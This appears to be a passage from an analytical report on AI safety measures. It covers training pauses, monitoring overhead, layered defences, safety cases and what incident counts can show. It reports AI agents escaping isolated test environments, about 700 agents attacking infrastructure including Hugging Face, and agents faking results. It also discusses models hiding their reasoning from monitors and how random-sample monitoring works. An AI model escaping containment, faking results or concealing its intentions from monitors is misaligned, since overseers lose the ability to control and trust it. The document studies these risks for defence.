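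A pause by one company also does nothing about hazards from other companies' models, and may encourage rivals to hurry. OpenAI said its pause put it at a competitive disadvantage, and that it must make such decisions without knowing whether other developers apply comparable standards, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). It has proposed shared standards that would require developers to demonstrate adequate safeguards before their models pass a set level of capability. Such standards could reduce the disadvantage of being careful, but OpenAI's proposal leaves open how anyone would enforce them. Anthropic delayed part of its own training by six weeks, and said the decision was unrelated to any security incident.

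### Displaced work and false assurance

Generic safeguards use staff and computing power that could go to other work. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's expanded monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covers. Stricter security also delayed research, and many projects had to wait until OpenAI could move them to safer environments. OpenAI prioritized moving safety and alignment work, which suggests the restrictions held up some of that work too.

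The effort displaced is sometimes product work rather than safety work. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* reports that Anthropic moved 150 product engineers to focus mainly on security, which probably takes effort away from new products. A small operator with one security engineer has less choice about which work to displace.

Suppose that engineer is so busy with the generic limit that the neglected filter removes only half of the listed loss instead of nine-tenths. At the original estimates, running both measures costs the operator 5.5, compared with 4 for a well-maintained filter alone, so her expected result is worse. But she can tolerate an unlisted loss of up to 15, compared with 10 for the filter alone. Whether she should accept this depends, as before, on how much she thinks she has missed. An advocate of the generic limit should at least count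 the neglect of the filter against it.

People may also trust a generic defence too much and leave out others. OpenAI had tested and validated its isolated environment before July, but the agents found previously unknown weaknesses in it, and the monitors that might have caught the agents were not running. OpenAI doesn't say the monitors were off because it trusted the isolation, but an organisation that believes its containment works has less reason to add a second defence. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) now says that developers should not rely on isolation alone, and describes four layers of protection.

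Layers of safety measures reduce false assurance only if people check what the layers have in common. For example, OpenAI's monitoring works better when a model states its intentions in its written reasoning. A change in training that made models less open could make them both more deceptive and harder to monitor, which would weaken two layers at once.

A written safety argument can expose such dependencies. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that developers should have structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Its guidelines cover alignment, containment and monitoring, and include alerts that automatically pause a run. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and accepts that it will be hard to make them as rigorous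 as those for aviation or nuclear power. The guidelines cover only training, so documentation that follows them would not be proof that the finished product is safe.

### What can a few incidents show?

A single failure disproves the claim that a defence always works, as the July and September breaches did for OpenAI's isolation. Incidents can also reveal dependencies and delays that nobody had modelled, such as a shared service or a shutdown that doesn't respond.

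Incident counts can't show how often a defence fails, because that requires knowing how often it was tried. METR has documented 44 incidents of agents from major developers acting against their users' intentions, escaping test environments or faking results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. The rate would be about 1 in 230 if these came from 10,000 runs, but about 1 in 230,000 if they came from ten million. Counts are also misleading because incidents differ so much in size: the July attack counts as one, although about 700 agents took part.

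Successes are just as hard to interpret. The monitors' quick response in September is encouraging, but monitors that catch only half of such breaches would have had a 50% chance of catching that one. It would take five catches in a row to make luck an unlikely explanation, since such monitors would manage that only about 3% of the time. The count would also omit any breach that the monitors missed and nobody discovered later.

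OpenAI has also estimated how its newer monitors would have performed in July by replaying the agents' recorded behaviour. The monitors raised an alert about 30 minutes after the first escape and more than 30 hours before the break-in at Hugging Face. Diario TI's *OpenAI* points out that this is the company's own reconstruction and that nobody has published an independent validation. OpenAI had also studied the incident for months before the replay, so the test gives some evidence of how well the monitors catch a repeat, but very little evidence of how well they would catch an unlisted hazard. OpenAI also found that the tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when a model ran with the instructions and software used in ChatGPT. If that is right, the July tests were much more dangerous than ordinary use, and their failure rate would be a poor guide to the rate in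 ordinary use. Wijk and colleagues did not check the claims in OpenAI's report.

METR wants companies to track such incidents systematically and to let independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones. It wants those researchers to have enough access to run the models involved and analyse their training data. That would help explain failures, but anyone defending a generic measure also needs evidence from runs in which no incident occurred.

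OpenAI's monitoring could supply some evidence about kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed. Its first stage checks a model's internal activity for worrying patterns. OpenAI is still assessing whether this stage detects unknown kinds of misbehaviour, so it also sends a random 5% of unflagged traffic to a second reviewer. The random sample doesn't depend on anyone's list of hazards, and a model can't predict which actions will be sampled. If reviewers examined 10,000 of these items and found nothing wrong, they could be about 95% confident that fewer than 3 in 10,000 unflagged items contained misbehaviour of a kind they would recognise.
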